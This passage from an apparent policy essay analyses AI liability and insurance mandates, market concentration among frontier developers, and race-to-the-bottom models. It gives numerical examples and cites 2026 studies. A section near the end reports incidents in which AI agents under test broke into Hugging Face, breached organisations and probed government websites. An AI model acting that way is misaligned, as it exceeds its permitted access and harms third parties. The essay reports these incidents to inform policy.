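The clearest danger to liability is that a developer becomes too important for the government to let it fail. Friedman thinks it might sometimes be better to rescue a failing frontier developer, partly because a foreign competitor might otherwise acquire its staff and technology. Ministers would find that argument harder to resist if hospitals, banks and the army relied on the company and only one other could replace it. The prospect of a rescue makes owners less careful, an effect economists call charity hazard.

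In the invented industry from the first section, a firm with $20bn in assets spends $20m a year on precautions because they cut its expected damages by $80m. If its owners think there is an 80% chance that the government would pay the damages, the precautions save them only $16m, which is less than they cost, so the owners stop paying for them. The same happens at any chance above 75%. A mandate could then replace a poor firm that skips precautions with a rich firm that also skips them.

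A government can reduce the problem by compensating the victims but letting the shareholders lose everything, as long as owners believe it would do so. Compulsory insurance also helps if the insurer charges less for good precautions, because a developer pays the premium every year whether or not the government would rescue it.

With fewer developers, failures are also more likely to happen together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a market estimate that, by late 2025, three companies supplied 88% of the models that businesses reach through programming interfaces. Suppose 100 hospitals rely on one model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that disables them all. If they split evenly among ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, an average of one hospital a year is still disabled, but the chance that all 100 are disabled in the same year is practically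 zero. Ten real models would share some faults, however, because developers use similar designs and overlapping training data.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that premature releases are more likely when firms' technologies resemble each other. They also find an opposing effect, because a firm may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments. A new developer with an unusual approach could therefore make the industry safer even though it increases the number of developers, and a fixed insurance requirement might exclude such a newcomer.

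Some advocates of concentration admit these drawbacks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that private developers join a single American-led project, which would cut the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one. It concedes that this would concentrate power further and could stifle other approaches.

It is less clear whether more developers would produce better safety research. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening on openness and AI safety, argues that people outside the large companies find failures that developers miss. But outsiders can do that without training a frontier model, as long as developers give them access or publish model weights, so this is a better argument for openness than for having more frontier developers.

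### Who would be removed

All the racing models treat developers as interchangeable at the start, so removing any one of them has the same average effect. Liability and insurance rules would instead remove particular developers, mostly those with little money. The difference matters in Armstrong and colleagues' last case, where every team knows every other team's ability and the winner's level of safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, the enmity between teams.

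Suppose four developers have abilities of 4.0, 3.8, 2.5 and 1.0, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is only 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a mandate excludes the two weakest developers, the chance is still 60%. If it excluded only the second-strongest, the leader would be 1.5 ahead of its nearest rival and could choose complete safety. Given the finances described earlier, the leaders' closest rivals are other rich companies, for which a $200m premium would be a small expense. Developers such as Mistral or Cohere would be the most likely to leave.

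An experiment offers some support for the idea that followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people for a race of uncertain length. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end.

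Players chose the unsafe option more often when their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this pattern was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The researchers had expected players to be safer when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% instead of 60%, but found no difference. This suggests that heavier liability may not slow a race, although company boards may not behave like players in a game. Excluding the stragglers would remove some developers who feel they must catch up, but one of the remaining leaders would still be behind and might feel the same pressure.

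Chinese developers are among the nearest followers of the leading American companies, and it would be hard for an American mandate to reach them. Artificial Analysis, which scores models on a combined index, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a 58 in late September 2026, on its page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi put its own open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 46.3 and two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, at 45 and 44.

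That gap of about 12 points can't be reliably converted into time. The highest score was 53 on 7 September, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, so the leaders gained five points in about three weeks. If that pace is at all typical, the followers are months behind. An American leader that slowed down for a year could then expect Chinese models to catch up, whether or not a mandate had excluded Cohere.

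In September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause," Axios reported. His point applies to restraint by the leading developers. Excluding a small American developer would hardly affect the country's lead, but it might send some of that developer's work abroad.

The effect on risk depends on how much of a closed developer's business moves to other developers and how dangerous they are. Suppose a mandate closes a developer whose models would have caused $100m of expected harm a year. 60% of its business goes to insured companies that would cause $20m of harm a year if they did all of the work, and 40% goes to a foreign developer. If the foreign developer is as dangerous as the one that closed, expected harm falls to $52m a year. If it is three times as dangerous, expected harm rises to $132m, and if it is 2.2 times as dangerous,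 expected harm stays the same. A law that covered everyone who sold to American customers, as the EU's directive does for Europe, would keep more of the business inside the rules, but it couldn't stop people from downloading free models.

Some work would move to open-weight models if a law exempted them, as the EU directive exempts some. Users could then run models that no insurer had examined.

Gan's model supports openness, because if every lab published its capabilities research at once, none could get ahead and each would slow down as if it were following the common rule. But in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the others publish. Full openness would also require the leading labs to give up their secrets, so letting a few followers publish their weights would not achieve it.

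### The intrusions and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nearly 700 agents were involved, according to a report covered by AFP (*Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). OpenAI also revealed that its agents had probed American government websites, and paused training of its latest models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, 2026).

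All six incidents came from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the richest developers in the world, either of which could pay a $20bn judgment. Their wealth and the threat of liability under existing law were not enough to prevent the incidents. The incidents are much weaker evidence on whether small developers are safer, because these two companies run far more of the most capable agents. If they ran 90% of all such work, and small developers were equally accident-prone for the work they did, there would be a 53% chance that all six incidents came from the two leaders. If small developers were twice as accident-prone, the chance would still be 30%. Anthropic and OpenAI also investigated and disclosed what had happened, whereas a smaller company might have lacked the staff to notice.

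The incidents weaken the argument for exclusion that a rule only rich developers can meet would leave only careful developers. To prevent this kind of harm, an insurer's inspection would have had to change how Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own tests. An insurer would have had that chance only if the law also required the richest developers to buy outside insurance.

The leaders' response was more encouraging. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, companies have a selfish reason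 to make such calls as well as a public-spirited one, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each company of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). The company had presumably trained the model before the essay appeared, so the launch is weak evidence that the call changed nothing. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Gan points out that it contains no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, the accord would not slow the race. If audits led every lab to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%, the modelled chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would also race faster.

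OpenAI's pause was an act of restraint by one company. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slowed to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Even the leaders did not all support a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry didn't need one, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta is rich enough to meet any insurance requirement proposed so far.
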